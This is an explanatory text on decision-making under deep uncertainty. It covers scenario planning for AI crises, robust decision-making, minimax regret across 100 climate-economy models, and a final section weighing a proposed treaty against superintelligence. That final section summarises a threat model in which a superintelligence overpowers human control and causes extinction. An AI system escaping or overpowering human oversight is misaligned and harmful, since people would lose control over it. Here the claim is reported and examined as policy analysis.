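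Britain had such a surprise in 2020. Influenza had been at the top of its risk register since 2008, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Planners had failed to consider a known possibility, which is easier to correct than true ignorance.

A longer list of scenarios can still be biased. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 national planning scenarios in the United States concerned terrorism, which skewed the preparations based on them. They recommend choosing a few dimensions in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and writing a scenario for every combination. Three yes-or-no dimensions give eight scenarios for each kind of threat. Planners can use this method to find combinations they had missed, but not to find a dimension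 that everyone has overlooked.

### Robust decision-making

Planners who cannot agree on probabilities can look for an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures. Robust decision-making is a procedure for finding one. The planners list the options, test each one in many models or scenarios, and find the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the options and test them again.

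In the opening example, the test would show that the targeted measure does badly when the probability is below 1 per cent and that preparedness does badly when it is well above that. The planners might then design a staged programme, which keeps some spare hospital capacity and prepares the targeted measure so that workers can finish it quickly after a warning. Suppose this saves 60 lives for certain and another 8,000 if the hazard occurs. Its expected value runs from 68 to 460, and it is the best of the three options for any probability between 0.5 and 3 per cent. Its largest regret is 40, compared with 90 for the targeted measure and 400 for preparedness, so the dispute about the probability matters less, though it remains unsettled.

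Sometimes the same options do well under many decision rules. Mengesha and colleagues rated how useful government powers would be in emergencies involving AI. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried, so a government could begin with these before agreeing on its attitude to risk. However, under a rule that counted only powers able to change the outcome decisively, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified most often, at 32 per cent. The results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 powers and relied on its own judgement.

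### A hundred climate models

Climate policy is a natural subject for this approach, because economists have many models of it and no agreed way to weight them. In July 2026 Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models from published components. They combined:

- five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions;
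- two models of how the climate responds;
- two assumptions about when the world could start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits (after 2050 or after 2100);
- five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

For each model, they calculated the path of emission cuts with the greatest expected welfare. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. A path's regret in a given model is how much less welfare it produces there than the best path for that model.

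The minimax-regret path, which has the smallest maximum regret, reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate paths reach net zero later, and 30 per cent reach it only after 2100. Peak warming under the minimax-regret path averages 2.2 °C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6 °C, depending on the model. Across all combinations of paths and models, peak warming averages 2.6 °C and reaches as high as 5 °C. Each model's figure is an average over its uncertain settings, so the real range is wider.

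Fast cuts do well by this standard because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes causes, on average, about four times as much regret as an equal shortfall, and the largest regret is about 15 times as great. The worst cases mostly come from the one damage estimate in which warming slows economic growth itself, so that losses accumulate. Economists dispute that estimate, but it has great influence under minimax regret, which doesn't require judging how likely it is to be right.

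Rennels and colleagues also designed a path that maximises average welfare with all the models weighted equally. It ends net emissions nearly 30 years later than the minimax-regret path, and they suggest that averaging models leads to weaker policy. But the candidate path with the lowest *average* regret ends net emissions in 2050, like the minimax-regret path. A path's average regret is the average of the best achievable welfare in each model, which is the same for every path, minus the path's own average welfare. With equal weights, minimising average regret is therefore the same goal as maximising average welfare. The two paths that pursue this goal differ because one was chosen from a list of 100 candidates and the other came from a separate calculation. The 30-year gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of aversion to regret.

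Researchers make value judgements before they run any model. The welfare calculation discounts future well-being by 0.5 per cent a year and assumes that an extra dollar matters twice as much to someone with half the income. When Rennels and colleagues raised both parameters, the paths generally became less strict, though the main findings held. They also had to choose which models to include, and whether to minimise the largest regret or the average regret. In *Optimization under uncertainty*, Jansson, Botta and Richter (2026) object more generally that climate-economy models use prices to combine unlike things, such as human lives and ice sheets, into a single cost. They would often prefer to show decision-makers the options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. The decision-makers would then have to make the value judgement themselves.

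The study is also limited as a guide to the worst catastrophes, because a result is robust only across the futures included in the models. Its population figures come from fixed scenarios, so no amount of warming can cause human extinction in any of the models. Its policies also never change as people learn more, whereas real governments could speed up or slow down.

### A treaty against superintelligence

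In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that an artificial superintelligence built with current techniques would cause human extinction, and proposed an international treaty to stop anyone from building one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used the proposal to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are deciding. The paper set out the harm a mistake in either direction would cause, without estimating a probability or recommending a decision.

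| | If the decision is a mistake | Whether governments can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the treaty and continue | Human extinction | They can sign later |
| Sign the treaty and stop | Lost economic, scientific and medical benefits; a disadvantage against countries that do not comply | They can withdraw and resume |

The choices differ more than the last column shows. Governments can sign later only if the disaster has not yet happened, while most of the benefits of AI would still be available after a delay. This is a reason for caution, but delay would also harm people if, for example, it postponed a cure for cancer by many years.

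Barrett and colleagues divide the book's argument into four claims: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that it would not share human aims, that it could overpower human control, and that the first fatal failure would be final. The case for the treaty also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the disaster and that governments must adopt it now. They think the book defends these two claims far less fully. They also point out that framing the decision this way leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI systems, action by a single country, and safer training methods.

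There is no direct evidence about a system that does not exist and has no close predecessor, so people can judge the argument only by its reasoning, by analogies and by evidence about present systems. A range of probabilities can represent this uncertainty, but the decision then depends heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose that estimates of how far the treaty would lower the chance of extinction run from zero to 3 percentage points. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, the treaty's expected benefit is between zero and 240 million lives. The cautious rule would reject the treaty if it had any cost, since the treaty might do nothing. Minimax regret would favour signing unless the cost were equivalent to more than 120 million lives. Maximality would permit either choice at any cost between zero and 240 million lives.
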